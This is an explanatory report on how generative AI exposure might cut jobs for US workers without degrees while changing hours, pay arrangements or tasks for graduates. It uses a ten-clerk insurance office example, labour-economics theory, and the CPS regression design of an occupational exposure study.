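# AI exposure and the form of labour-market adjustment for workers with and without degrees

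## The question and the ways a labour market can adjust

One hypothesis is that generative AI, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, causes workers without a bachelor's degree to lose their jobs. Under this hypothesis, graduates mostly keep theirs but work different hours, move to part-time or project-based work, or do different tasks.

The idea goes back to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), which compared US occupations by how much of their work AI could do. In November 2026, Dominski and Lee, joined by Tyler Boes, revised the study with data to June 2026 and found no clear sign that AI had shortened graduates' working week. "Graduate" here means anyone with a bachelor's degree or higher, so non-graduates include people with some college or a two-year associate degree. "Losing work" also needs defining, because an employer with less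 work to offer can cut back in several ways.

### One office, ten people

Suppose an insurance office employs ten people for 40 hours a week each, and new software takes over 40 of the 400 hours of work.

The manager can dismiss one person, which leaves nine people working 360 hours. Economists call this a separation, a term that also covers quits and retirements. Or the manager can wait until someone retires and not replace them. This also leaves nine people working 360 hours, but nobody is dismissed. The adjustment happens through entry, and the loss falls on an applicant whom the office would otherwise have hired. Both options change the number of people employed, which is called adjustment on the extensive margin.

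The manager could instead keep all ten people and cut each to 36 hours, which also reduces the weekly total by 40 hours. This is adjustment on the intensive margin, the hours of people who stay employed. Those hours can also rise. If the manager dismisses one person and the software then saves no time, the nine who remain need to work about 44 hours each to get through the original 400.

The third thing that can change is job structure, the way the office organises its work into jobs. Eight people might keep their full week while two go down to 20 hours and perhaps look for a second job. The manager might end one clerk's permanent post and bring the same person back as a contractor whenever files pile up. Or headcount and hours might stay the same while the tasks change, so that the ten people spend the freed 40 hours on difficult phone calls or on checking the software's output.

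These categories overlap. For example, a clerk who goes from 40 hours a week to 20 belongs in two of them. Averages can also mislead. If eight people work 40 hours a week and two work 20, the average is 36 hours. If the two part-timers leave, the average rises to 40, although nobody works longer hours. A change in an average that comes from who is in the group is called a composition effect.

### What the official figures would show

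The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey that has run since 1940. The sample holds about 60,000 eligible households, or roughly 110,000 people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the results. Interviewers ask what each person did in one week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. Under the Bureau's *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, anyone who did at least one hour of paid work that week counts as employed. Full-time means 35 or more usual hours a week.

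| What the manager does | People employed | Weekly hours | Where the change would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses one person | 9 | 360 | Employment, and unemployment if the person looks for work |
| Does not replace a retiree | 9 | 360 | Employment |
| Cuts everyone to 36 hours | 10 | 360 | Average hours only; all ten still count as full-time |
| Moves two people to 20 hours | 10 | 360 | Average hours and the part-time share |
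| Turns one post into project work | 9 staff, 1 contractor | Up to 400 | Self-employment |
| Changes the tasks | 10 | 400 | Nowhere |

In the last four rows, headline employment does not change, but in three of them some workers may have lost a large part of their income.

The table simplifies some cases. The Bureau adds up a person's usual hours across all jobs, so a clerk who drops from 40 hours to 20 and finds another 15 in a shop counts as full-time again. A former clerk who now freelances counts as employed after one hour's work in the week, even if the business makes a loss.

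Applicants who were never hired are the hardest to find in the data. The CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A dismissed insurance clerk is therefore counted as an unemployed insurance clerk, but an applicant for the same job who last worked in a café is counted among unemployed café staff, and someone looking for a first job is counted under no occupation. Applicants who have not actively searched for work in the past four weeks are generally not counted as unemployed at all. Employers can therefore stop hiring into an occupation while its unemployment rate hardly changes.

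### Who gets help

Who can draw unemployment insurance also depends on the form of the adjustment. This joint federal and state programme replaces part of the wage for people who lose a job through no fault of their own, so it suits a dismissed clerk with a steady work record but is poorly suited to workers affected in other ways.

A labour market can adjust through shorter hours. Every state allows some partial unemployment benefits, typically after a significant and temporary cut in hours, according to *Updating Partial Benefits*, a guide from the workers' advocacy organisation NELP. How large the cut must be depends on a formula. In Massachusetts, a person is partially unemployed only in a week when their pay, excluding certain earnings, is below the benefit they would receive if they had no work, according to the Massachusetts Board of Review's *Board of Review Decision 352-MTPT-3858*.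 That benefit is half the average weekly wage, up to $1,105 before allowances for dependants, and the state disregards earnings worth a third of the benefit, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).

A clerk on $1,000 a week would thus have a benefit of $500, and would have to earn less than about $667 to receive any of it. Going from 40 hours to 36 would leave the clerk earning $900, which is too much to qualify. The clerk would have to work under 27 hours. Because the benefit is capped, better-paid staff would have to lose a larger share of their pay, and someone on $3,000 a week would have to lose more than half. Massachusetts is also among the more generous states; in Mississippi the cap is $235. States differ in how much of a worker's earnings they disregard, but since most set the benefit at around half of past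 pay or less, workers who lose a tenth of their hours will rarely receive anything.

Work sharing, or short-time compensation, would suit the ten people at 36 hours. It pays workers a pro-rated benefit when their employer cuts hours instead of jobs. But when the Congressional Research Service published *Compensated Work Sharing Arrangements (Short-Time Compensation) as an Alternative to Layoffs* some years ago, only about half of the states had passed work-sharing laws, and few firms and workers took part.

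First-time job seekers who aren't hired usually get no unemployment benefits, because states require a record of past earnings or work. California requires earnings of $1,300 in a single quarter, or $900 with enough pay in other quarters, and Washington requires 680 hours of work. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* lists new graduates among the groups the system typically excludes, along with contractors and other self-employed people, an estimated 16.5 million workers in 2025. It also reports that 4.8 million people worked part-time in July 2025 because an employer had cut their hours or they could not find a full-time job.

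These gaps also matter for research. The California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) combines benefit claims with occupational exposure scores to look for AI-related job loss. Claims are an early indicator, but they reflect laid-off people who do not quickly find other work. In the insurance office, claims would show the dismissal and little else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly explains that it runs a household survey because insurance records cover only people who have applied for benefits.

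### Exposure and adoption

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Researchers calculate it from ratings of the occupation's tasks or abilities. Exposure can differ greatly from adoption, which is whether people use AI at work.

In Dominski and Lee's revised scores, the exposure of a residual group of office and administrative support workers rose by 58.5 points on a hundred-point scale from pre-ChatGPT machine learning to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision. Exposure rose almost as much for software developers (57.1 points) and web developers (56.1). Yet in surveys from 2025 and 2026, 79 percent of the software developers reported using generative AI at work, against 44 percent of the office workers and 43 percent of the web developers. Some occupation figures in these surveys rest on as few as 20 respondents, so small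 gaps mean little, but a gap of 35 points is harder to dismiss. Across 141 occupations, the correlation between use and the rise in exposure is 0.71, so the rise in exposure accounts for about half of the variation in use.

Exposure scores are based on descriptions of an occupation's work and ignore whether anyone uses AI. This makes them less dependent on employers' decisions to adopt it, which labour-market conditions influence. For example, an office that cannot find clerks may buy AI software because of the shortage, so heavy AI use would coincide with low staffing even though AI had displaced no one. Researchers can also compute exposure scores for nearly every occupation. However, a highly exposed occupation may include many workplaces where nothing has changed.

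A high exposure score also doesn't show whether AI replaces the worker or helps. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one high-skilled worker and two low-skilled ones, where AI can do a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks. The firm might use the freed time to give the high-skilled worker some of the low-skilled workers' tasks, then let a low-skilled worker go. AI has eliminated a job, but the person who lost it may not be in an exposed occupation. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations would be misleading here, because the exposed occupation would look safer.

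### Who works in exposed occupations

Dominski and Lee sort 451 occupations into four groups of about equal size, or quartiles, by how much their exposure has risen. The share of graduates rises from 11 percent in the least exposed quartile to 63 percent in the most exposed. In 2023 the average hourly wage was about $21 in the bottom quartile and $46 in the top one (in 2020 dollars). The bottom quartile also had larger shares of part-time workers (23 percent against 8 percent) and of workers under 30 (nearly a third against fewer than a fifth). Any comparison of more and less exposed work is therefore partly a comparison of well-paid office staff with cleaners, roofers and dishwashers.

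In the most exposed quartile, 63 percent of workers have a bachelor's degree, but the other 37 percent, about 15 million of 41 million people in 2023, do not. Many of these workers without a degree are in office and administrative support, which employs 11 percent of all US workers. Exposure in these occupations rose by 41 points on average, close to the rise in business, legal and engineering occupations. For example, exposure rose about as much for medical transcriptionists as for software developers, but 35 percent of transcriptionists have a degree, compared with 88 percent of developers. Transcriptionists earn around $14 an hour, while developers earn $52.

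On the same figures, roughly four in ten graduates work in the most exposed quartile, compared with fewer than one in five non-graduates. The hypothesis about non-graduates losing their jobs applies mainly to the minority who do clerical and customer-facing desk work.

### Reading the estimates

Dominski and Lee divide a survey of 110,000 people by occupation and quarter, which leaves about a hundred respondents in the median occupation, even before they are split by education. There are no respondents for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the survey. If 8 out of 100 respondents work part-time, the true share could easily be 5 or 11 percent, because the result depends on whom the interviewers happened to reach. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is 2.7 percentage points in this example if the hundred are treated as a simple random sample. Pooling hundreds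 of occupations reduces the uncertainty but does not eliminate it.

Economists usually print the standard error in brackets after the estimate. For an invented result of −4.0 (1.5), two standard errors either way give a range from −7 to −1. This range excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. For −4.0 (3.0), the range runs from −10 to 2. The data would be compatible with a large fall or a small rise, so the result would not prove that nothing happened.

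Changes in the number of workers are mostly measured in log points, calculated as 100 times the change in the natural logarithm. For small changes, a log point is about one percent. The insurance office that goes from ten people to nine loses 10 percent of its staff, or 10.5 log points. Hiring a tenth person again is an 11.1 percent gain, but it is still 10.5 log points, so the unit gives a loss and its reversal the same size. Changes in unemployment rates and part-time shares are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 4 to 5 percent is one point.

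The estimates in the revised study are also relative. They give the difference in outcome associated with one standard deviation more exposure growth. The standard deviation, which measures how widely occupations are spread, is about 12 points here, roughly the gap in exposure growth between the average office and administrative support occupation and the average computer occupation. For two occupations that far apart, an employment estimate of −4 would mean that employment grew by 4 log points less in the one whose exposure grew more. Its employment could still have risen, for example by 2 log points if the other's rose by 6.

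## Why employers might cut jobs for some workers and hours or tasks for others

The insurance office needs 360 hours instead of 400 only if its workload stays the same. If the software makes policies cheaper and the office wins more customers, it may need all 400 hours again, or more. The employer therefore decides both how many hours of work to buy and how to divide them among people. Total hours equal the number of workers times the hours each person works, so for small changes, the percentage change in total hours is roughly the sum of the percentage changes in those two numbers. A 5 percent cut in total hours could mean 5 percent fewer workers, weeks that are 5 percent shorter, or some of each.

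### How much work is left

The total depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, or e, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses it to derive a simple rule. Let A be output per hour, L total hours and w the hourly wage. Competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of one unit, p = w/A. Customers buy D(p) units at that price, and producing them takes L = D(p)/A hours. When A rises by 1 percent, the price falls by 1 percent and sales rise by e percent, but each unit takes 1 percent less work. So

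d ln L / d ln A = e − 1

and a productivity gain of g changes total hours by roughly (e − 1)g.

If e is 0.5, a gain of 10 percent raises sales by about 5 percent and reduces the office's total hours by about 5 percent, from 400 to about 380. If e is 1.5, sales grow by about 15 percent and hours rise by 5 percent, to about 420. The drop from 400 hours to 360 assumes that e is zero, meaning cheaper insurance attracts no new customers.

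Bessen assumes that competition passes the saving on to customers, that wages and incomes stay constant, and that technology makes workers more productive rather than replacing them entirely. If the insurer has no serious competitor and keeps its prices unchanged, sales do not grow, and the effect on the office is the same as if e were zero.

Elasticity can also change over time. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills needed more workers. By the late twentieth century, most people had all the cloth they wanted. Broadwoven textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes some of that loss to trade. For AI, the equivalent question is how much demand for an occupation's output is unmet. An employer needs one payslip per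 employee per month however cheap payslips become, but could probably use a lot more software. Under the rule, effects on graduates and non-graduates differ only if they work on products with different elasticities.

A 10 percent productivity gain is plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experiments in real workplaces found gains of 15 to 30 percent on the tasks they studied. If such a task takes up a third of the week, the gain for the whole job is about 5 to 8 percent.

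Bessen's rule is too optimistic if AI can do a job without the worker. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds this condition, arguing that cheaper output expands an occupation when demand is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for labour. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with either people or AI. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, Bessen's rule predicts job growth, but unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. An average run loses 21.6 jobs, 13.0 through reduced hiring and 8.6 through layoffs. The rise in unemployment shrinks to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, but they show that an elasticity slightly above one may not be enough for job growth.

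Bessen's rule also does not specify the timing of these changes. In their review of theories in this field, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that most compare the economy before and after a change and handle the transition poorly. A displaced worker may be unemployed during that transition even if total hours eventually recover.

### Nine people or ten

Suppose the workload stays the same, so the office has 360 hours a week to share among clerks who earn $25 an hour. Nine clerks at 40 hours and ten at 36 hours both cost $9,000 a week in wages. But each clerk also costs, say, $200 a week regardless of hours, for things like health insurance and software licences, so keeping the tenth costs an extra $200 a week.

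On the other hand, a manager who dismisses someone and later needs ten full-time people again has to recruit and train a replacement. If this costs $30,000, it equals 150 weeks of the extra $200. Keeping ten people pays only if the work comes back within 150 weeks, or just under three years. For a worker who costs $6,000 to replace, the limit is 30 weeks. (This ignores interest, severance pay and the chance that someone quits over a 10 percent pay cut.)

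Shorter hours are often a sensible response to a recession, because most recessions end well within three years. Hours lost to software may never come back. If they don't, the employer won't need to replace the workers it dismisses, so dismissal is cheaper than cutting hours. This is a serious weakness in the idea that employers would respond to AI by cutting graduates' hours, because that idea is based on temporary slumps.

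In practice the manager won't know whether the work will return. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that it returns after a year, and otherwise it never does. Keeping everyone for the year costs $10,400 and saves an expected $10,000 in replacement costs, so keeping everyone and cutting jobs cost about the same.

The economist Walter Oi developed this kind of reasoning in a 1962 article on labour as a "quasi-fixed factor", an input that is partly a running cost and partly an investment. In the article's central passage, reproduced in Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016), Oi treats hiring costs as a firm's investment in its workforce. He restated the argument in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor* (1983) and traced the basic idea to a 1923 book by J. M. Clark.

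An employer hires someone whose expected weekly output covers the wage plus a weekly share of the recruitment and training costs. Dismissing the worker does not recover those costs, so the employer does better to keep the worker as long as their output is worth more than the wage alone. Suppose the wage is $1,000 a week. If training costs come to $250 a week over the expected length of the job, the worker's output must be worth $1,250 a week at the start, and it can fall by a fifth before dismissal saves money. If training costs come to $50 a week, dismissal saves money after a fall of about 5 percent.

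College graduates typically get more training. *Human Capital and Unemployment Dynamics* (Cairó and Cajner, 2014) uses a 1982 survey in which newly hired college graduates needed an average of 18.2 weeks to become fully trained, compared with 12.0 weeks for people with only a high-school diploma and 10.2 for high-school dropouts. Between 1976 and 2010, unemployed people found work at similar rates whatever their education, but college graduates became unemployed much less often. Among high-school graduates, Cairó and Cajner also found lower separation rates in occupations with more training. So the training may protect workers more than the degree itself does.

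But the survey is very old, and a gap of six weeks isn't enormous. Oi also came to think that firm-specific skills matter only in firms with a thousand employees or more, which would make the ten-person office a poor example. Training protects workers only while the skill remains useful. If AI can do what the employer spent 18 weeks teaching, the value of the worker's output may fall by much more than a fifth.

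Employers have not yet spent anything on training new applicants, so they lose no training investment by not hiring them. If training costs matter, employers should therefore reduce graduate employment mostly by hiring fewer graduates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites firm-level work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that fits this prediction. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell relative to senior employment, mainly because the firms slowed junior hiring rather than because more juniors left.

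### When a shorter week saves nothing

The calculation above assumes hourly pay. If the ten clerks are instead on fixed salaries of $1,000 a week, then including fixed costs, ten people at 36 hours cost $12,000 a week and nine at 40 hours cost $10,800. Keeping the tenth person costs $1,200 a week instead of $200, so the work would have to return within 25 weeks, rather than 150, to justify keeping them.

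Most graduates are salaried. In *High-Skilled Labor Cyclicality and the Role of Pay Type* (2023), Bush reports that 30 percent of graduates earn an hourly wage, compared with 70 percent of non-graduates. Cutting a salaried worker's hours without cutting the salary amounts to giving paid time off, which a struggling firm wants to avoid because it would rather have its salaried staff work longer.

Many salaried professionals in the US are exempt from overtime rules, and U.S. Department of Labor guidance requires their employers to pay them their full salary for any week in which they do any work, however few hours that is. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Department does accept a salary cut that the employer sets in advance together with a shorter normal week, such as 20 percent less pay for a four-day week, as long as the employer is not trying to evade the salary rule. Employers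 can therefore save money by reducing graduates' hours, but they have to deliberately change the terms of employment, whereas a manager of hourly staff can just schedule fewer shifts.

### What happened in past recessions

Manufacturers have traditionally cut hours before jobs, a pattern that *Response to recession* (Rones, 1981) describes for the preceding three decades. The pattern was so regular that average weekly hours in manufacturing served as a leading indicator of the business cycle. Among production workers, overtime responds most, according to the Federal Reserve's *Weekly Hours, Overtime, and Employment of Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019), probably because it is expensive and employers can cut it without dismissing anyone.

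Bush has the most direct comparison of graduates and non-graduates. It uses CPS data from 1994 to 2019 on private-sector workers aged 25 to 60, removes long-run trends, and adjusts for age, occupation, industry and other characteristics. The figures below are standard deviations over time, so they measure the size of a typical swing over the business cycle.

| | Non-graduates | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
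| Hours per worker | 0.74% | 0.56% |
| Employment rate | 2.29% | 1.25% |

Non-graduates had larger swings in both employment and hours. The swings in hours were small, at about 18 minutes in a 40-hour week for non-graduates and 13 minutes for graduates. Bredemeier and Winkler (2014) likewise found in *The employment dynamics of different population groups over the business cycle* that the employment of less educated people fluctuates more, and that groups with stronger fluctuations are affected by a shock earlier.

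This evidence gives some support to the idea that graduates adjust more through hours, but only relative to changes in their employment. Employment swung about three times as much as hours for non-graduates and a bit over twice as much for graduates. In absolute terms, graduates' hours were steadier than non-graduates' hours. If AI worked like a recession, we would expect fewer jobs among non-graduates and rather small changes in hours for either group.

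Bush's results also support the argument about salaries. If workers with and without degrees had the same mix of hourly and salaried jobs, the gap in hours swings would shrink by 44 percent. When workers are grouped by pay type instead of education, salaried workers had smaller swings in hours per worker than hourly workers (0.54 against 0.78 percent) but larger swings in the number employed (2.13 against 1.74 percent). Total hours varied by almost the same amount in both groups, so firms seem to have made similar cuts in different ways. However, Bush's model wrongly predicts larger employment swings for hourly workers, so pay type explains the differences in hours better than the differences in employment.

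### Which tasks the software takes over

The example so far has specified only that the office needs 40 fewer hours of work. In the next group of theories, the employer's choice depends on which tasks made up those hours.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe opposing effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect reduces demand because software takes over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect increases demand because software lowers costs, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks can also appear in which people have an advantage, which might include checking the software's output.

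The productivity effect depends on how much money the software saves. Suppose the office's only cost is 400 hours of labour a week at $25 an hour, or $10,000, and software replaces 40 of those hours, which cost $1,000. If the software costs $950 to do that work, total costs fall by half a percent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales hardly grow, and the office needs about 363 hours of human work. If the software costs $100, it displaces the same 40 hours, but total costs fall by 9 percent, sales grow by about 15 percent, and the office needs about 415 hours, more than it started with. Acemoglu and Restrepo accordingly argue that mediocre automation can threaten workers more than "brilliant" automation, because it replaces people without making anything much cheaper.

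Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, distinguish between AI exposure concentrated in a few tasks and exposure spread across most of a job, a difference that average exposure scores miss. Two clerks might each spend ten hours a week on each of four tasks. If AI takes over one task completely for the first clerk and a quarter of every task for the second, both have ten hours free and the same average exposure, but only the first can put those hours into three tasks that AI does not touch. An automated expense-report system creates concentrated exposure, while a customer-service chatbot creates exposure across most of a job.

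Hampole and colleagues used résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023 to identify what firms used AI for, and matched these uses to tasks. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect employment, so the study used differences in where firms recruit to estimate AI's effect. A firm could adopt AI more cheaply if the universities it usually recruited from produced more AI specialists. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure to AI reduced its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while a similar increase in how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5 percent.

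Better-paid occupations had the strongest displacement but also gained the most from concentrated exposure. AI-adopting firms also grew faster, and once this growth is included, highly exposed, well-paid occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. This is a reason to expect changed tasks more than lost jobs among graduates. But the data end in 2023, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI. Chatbots that can draft, summarise and calculate might spread exposure across more of a professional's tasks than earlier, narrower tools did.

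Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, ask how difficult the automated tasks are compared with the rest of the job. They assume that everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If software takes over the hardest ones, more people qualify, so employment rises and wages fall. Automating the easiest tasks leaves work that fewer people qualify for, so employment falls and wages rise.

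The main example is two clerical occupations that computers transformed. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. For stock and inventory clerks, computers took over the harder record-keeping, so the counting and stocking remained.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
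| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Wages are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, measuring expertise by how rare and specialised the words in task descriptions were. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Their wages fell, but many more people could do the job.

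The two kinds of clerk would have similar exposure scores, yet their employment moved in opposite directions. Non-graduates may be able to enter a graduate job if AI does the hard part of it, but they may lose the clerical jobs through which they used to get in if AI does the routine part. Autor and Thompson's explanation is not the only possible one for the accounting clerks. Their model assumes an elasticity above one, and they acknowledge that firms may already have had all the bookkeeping they needed, in which case the jobs disappeared because of weak demand rather than a shortage of qualified people.

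### Why hours might get longer

AI shortens tasks, which would reduce hours, and workers who earn more because of AI may choose to take more time off. However, *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports longer hours in exposed occupations and gives three reasons why AI might lengthen them.

If AI helps a worker produce more per hour, each hour of work becomes more valuable, so both worker and employer have a reason to add hours. If AI replaces what the worker does, they have a reason to cut hours instead.

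AI also makes work easier to monitor. In the model Jiang and colleagues use, pay consists of a fixed sum plus a share of measured output. When luck strongly affects measured output, a large share makes income risky, and employers have to compensate workers for the risk, so they keep the share small. With better measurement, they can link pay more closely to effort, and people work more. This applies much more to employees than to the self-employed.

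The remaining reason is bargaining power. Workers who receive most of the gains can afford more leisure. If employers keep the gains, or competition forces them to pass the gains on to customers, workers get little extra income and have no more reason than before to work fewer hours. Salaried workers may be especially affected, because employers don't pay them for extra hours.

Average hours can also rise after layoffs, either because the remaining staff take on extra work or because the people laid off worked shorter hours than those who stayed. Jiang and colleagues think staff cuts are unlikely to explain their results, but any study of average hours has to account for both possibilities.

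### What each mechanism predicts

Dominski and Lee originally proposed that graduates in exposed occupations would keep their jobs and work shorter weeks, which is the expected result if training costs matter most to employers. If salaries matter most, employers who need less work would cut graduate jobs instead, and graduates' hours would stay the same or rise. Data on graduates' hours are therefore a good test of the original hypothesis, though a fall in hours would not prove that AI caused it.

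The table compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones. Only the rows on training and pay are based on evidence about degrees. The rows on expertise use a degree as a rough sign of expertise, which is often wrong for individual workers. A dash means the theory makes no clear prediction.

| Mechanism | Group | Employment | Unemployment | Hours per worker | Part-time work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
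| Sales grow too little to offset the saved labour | Both | Falls | Rises | May fall instead | May rise instead |
| Sales grow more than enough to offset it | Both | Rises | Falls | May rise instead | May fall instead |
| Training is costly to replace | Non-graduates | Falls | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| | Graduates | Falls less, mainly through hiring | Rises less, mainly among entrants | Falls | Rises if weeks drop below 35 hours |
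| Salaries do not fall with hours | Non-graduates, mostly hourly | Falls less | Rises less | Falls | Rises |
| | Graduates, mostly salaried | Falls more | Rises more | Steady or rises | Little change |
| AI affects most tasks in a job | Both | Falls | Rises | – | – |
| AI affects a few tasks in a job | Both | Falls less, or rises | Little change | – | – |
| AI takes over the expert tasks | Non-graduates | Rises as more people qualify | Falls | – | – |
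| | Graduates | May fall as competition grows | May rise | – | – |
| AI takes over the simple tasks | Non-graduates | Falls as fewer people qualify | Rises | – | – |
| | Graduates | Falls less, or rises | Little change | – | – |
| AI makes each hour more valuable or easier to monitor | Both | – | – | Rises | May fall |

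## How occupation comparisons try to tell job loss from changed hours

The theories predict different combinations of employment, unemployment and hours, so researchers can partly tell them apart by measuring all three in the same occupations. They usually score each occupation's AI exposure, then check whether outcomes changed more in more exposed occupations after generative AI arrived. Dominski and Lee, joined by Tyler Boes, do this with CPS data in the 2026 revision of their paper.

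### Scoring the occupations

O\*NET, a US government database, describes the work of different occupations in 19,281 task statements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, split these tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimated how much of its task's time each subtask takes. Haiku and two other inexpensive models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then rated every subtask at four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps) and agents. The splitting and rating cost about $520 in usage fees.

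The models answered three questions about each subtask:

- A: What percentage of the worker's time could AI save?
- B: Could AI complete the subtask alone to a professional standard?
- C: Would a person still have an advantage over AI?

B and C are yes-or-no questions. Weighting the answers by time gives three ratings from 0 to 100 for the whole task, and the exposure score is

E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3

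The formula subtracts C from 100 because a human advantage makes a task less exposed. Here are Haiku's ratings of AI agents for preparing a tax return:

| Subtask | Share of time | A: time saved | B: AI completes it alone | C: human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Enter data into tax software | 20% | 70% | Yes | No |
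| Review the return | 15% | 65% | Yes | No |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | 30% | No | Yes |
| Authorise submission | 8% | 35% | No | Yes |

The average time saved is 55.1 percent. An agent could complete subtasks that take up 80 percent of the time, and people keep an advantage in the other 20 percent, so the score is (55.1 + 80 + 80) / 3 = 71.7. The score for reasoning models is 42.7. Nearly all of the difference comes from B, because Haiku rated reasoning models as unable to complete any of the six subtasks alone. A few yes-or-no ratings can therefore change a score substantially, and the three models' ratings differ most on how much agents add.

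An occupation's score averages the three models' scores for its tasks, with more weight on tasks that more of its workers report doing. The average occupation scores about 12 for pre-ChatGPT machine learning, 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents.

The level of the scores depends on how tasks are rated, so a score of 45 does not mean that AI can do 45 percent of the job. When the same models rated each task as a whole instead of by subtask, Haiku's average for agents dropped from 47 to 33. The ratings of time saved and completion also allow for cost, regulation and employers' readiness, without which the scores are about 12 points higher. The ranking is more reliable than the level. Across tasks, the correlation between any two of the models is 0.87 to 0.91, and the regressions depend mostly on which occupations' exposure rose more than others'.

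To validate the exposure scores, Dominski and Lee compared them with workers' reported use of generative AI. The correlation was 0.71 for the rise in exposure, compared with 0.57 for the level of exposure to agents and about zero for the level of exposure to pre-ChatGPT machine learning. This is one reason the study uses the rise in exposure instead of its level.

An older measure, which Eloundou and colleagues built with GPT-4 in March 2023, predicts use just as well (0.73), so the subtasks and stages add little to that prediction. The new scores come from models run in 2026 and might reflect information about which occupations had already lost jobs, which the GPT-4 ratings could not. With the GPT-4 ratings, the estimated fall in the number of workers under 30 is 10.3 log points instead of 8.2, so such information is unlikely to explain the result.

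### Comparing changes over three years

Suppose exposure rises by 44 points for claims clerks and 20 points for bus drivers. The 24-point gap is two standard deviations of about 12 points each. Over three years, the number of clerks falls by 10.5 log points and the number of drivers rises by 1.5. The difference is 12 log points, or 6 per standard deviation of exposure growth. This difference-in-differences comparison uses the change in the number of drivers to estimate what would have happened to the number of clerks if the clerks' exposure had risen less.

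Dominski and Lee do the same for 451 occupations with a regression:

Y(o, t) − Y(o, t − 3) = β ΔE(o) + γ′X(o, t − 3) + δ(t) + ε(o, t)

- Y(o, t) is an outcome in occupation o at time t, such as the unemployment rate or the logarithm of employment. The left-hand side is its change over three years.
- ΔE(o) is the occupation's rise in exposure, in standard deviations. β is the estimate of interest, the difference in the outcome's change that goes with one more standard deviation.
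- X(o, t − 3) is a set of twelve workforce shares at the start of the three years. They cover sex, age, race, education and region, and γ′ holds their coefficients.
- δ(t) is the change common to all occupations in that period, for example because the economy weakened.
- ε(o, t) is everything else, including sampling error.

The main estimates combine the change between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026 with the change between the second quarters of those years. Occupations with more workers get more weight.

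The employment estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for workforce shares. For all workers, it is −1.89 log points per standard deviation of exposure (standard error 1.45). Exposure rose by 31 points, or 2.6 standard deviations, more in the top quartile of occupations than in the bottom one, so the estimate implies about 5 log points less employment growth in the top quartile. Total employment rose by 0.9 log points in the top quartile and 1.3 in the bottom one, a gap of 0.4. The regression gives a larger gap because it adjusts for the workforce shares, averages the growth of individual occupations instead of adding up their workers, and fits a straight line through all of them. The implied 5-point gap is very uncertain, as two standard errors either way give a range from about −12 to +3 log points.

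Results can also depend on how the researchers group the months. The estimate for unemployment is 0.16 percentage points (0.12) with quarterly data, which is compatible with no change, and 0.29 (0.13) with six-month averages, which suggests a small rise. The six-month averages are less noisy but cover slightly different months.

### Using every quarter

The three-year comparison ignores what happened in between. Dominski and Lee therefore run another regression on every quarter from early 2023 to mid-2026:

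Y(o, t) = α(o) + δ(t) + β E(o, t) + ε(o, t)

E(o, t) is the occupation's exposure score for the kind of AI in use in quarter t. It switches to the chatbot score in the second quarter of 2023, the reasoning-model score in the first quarter of 2025 and the agent score in the first quarter of 2026. α(o) is an occupation fixed effect, a constant for each occupation that removes permanent differences, such as bus drivers always being more likely to work part-time. δ(t) is a quarter fixed effect, which removes anything that affects all occupations equally in that quarter. β measures whether an occupation's outcome is unusually high or low, relative to other occupations, when its exposure is unusually high relative to theirs.

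This version has no workforce controls, so it does not remove trends common to occupations with similar workforces, such as those with many graduates. The choice of switching dates also assumes that employers respond immediately. If they take a year to reorganise after reasoning models arrive, the regression wrongly attributes the resulting change to agents.

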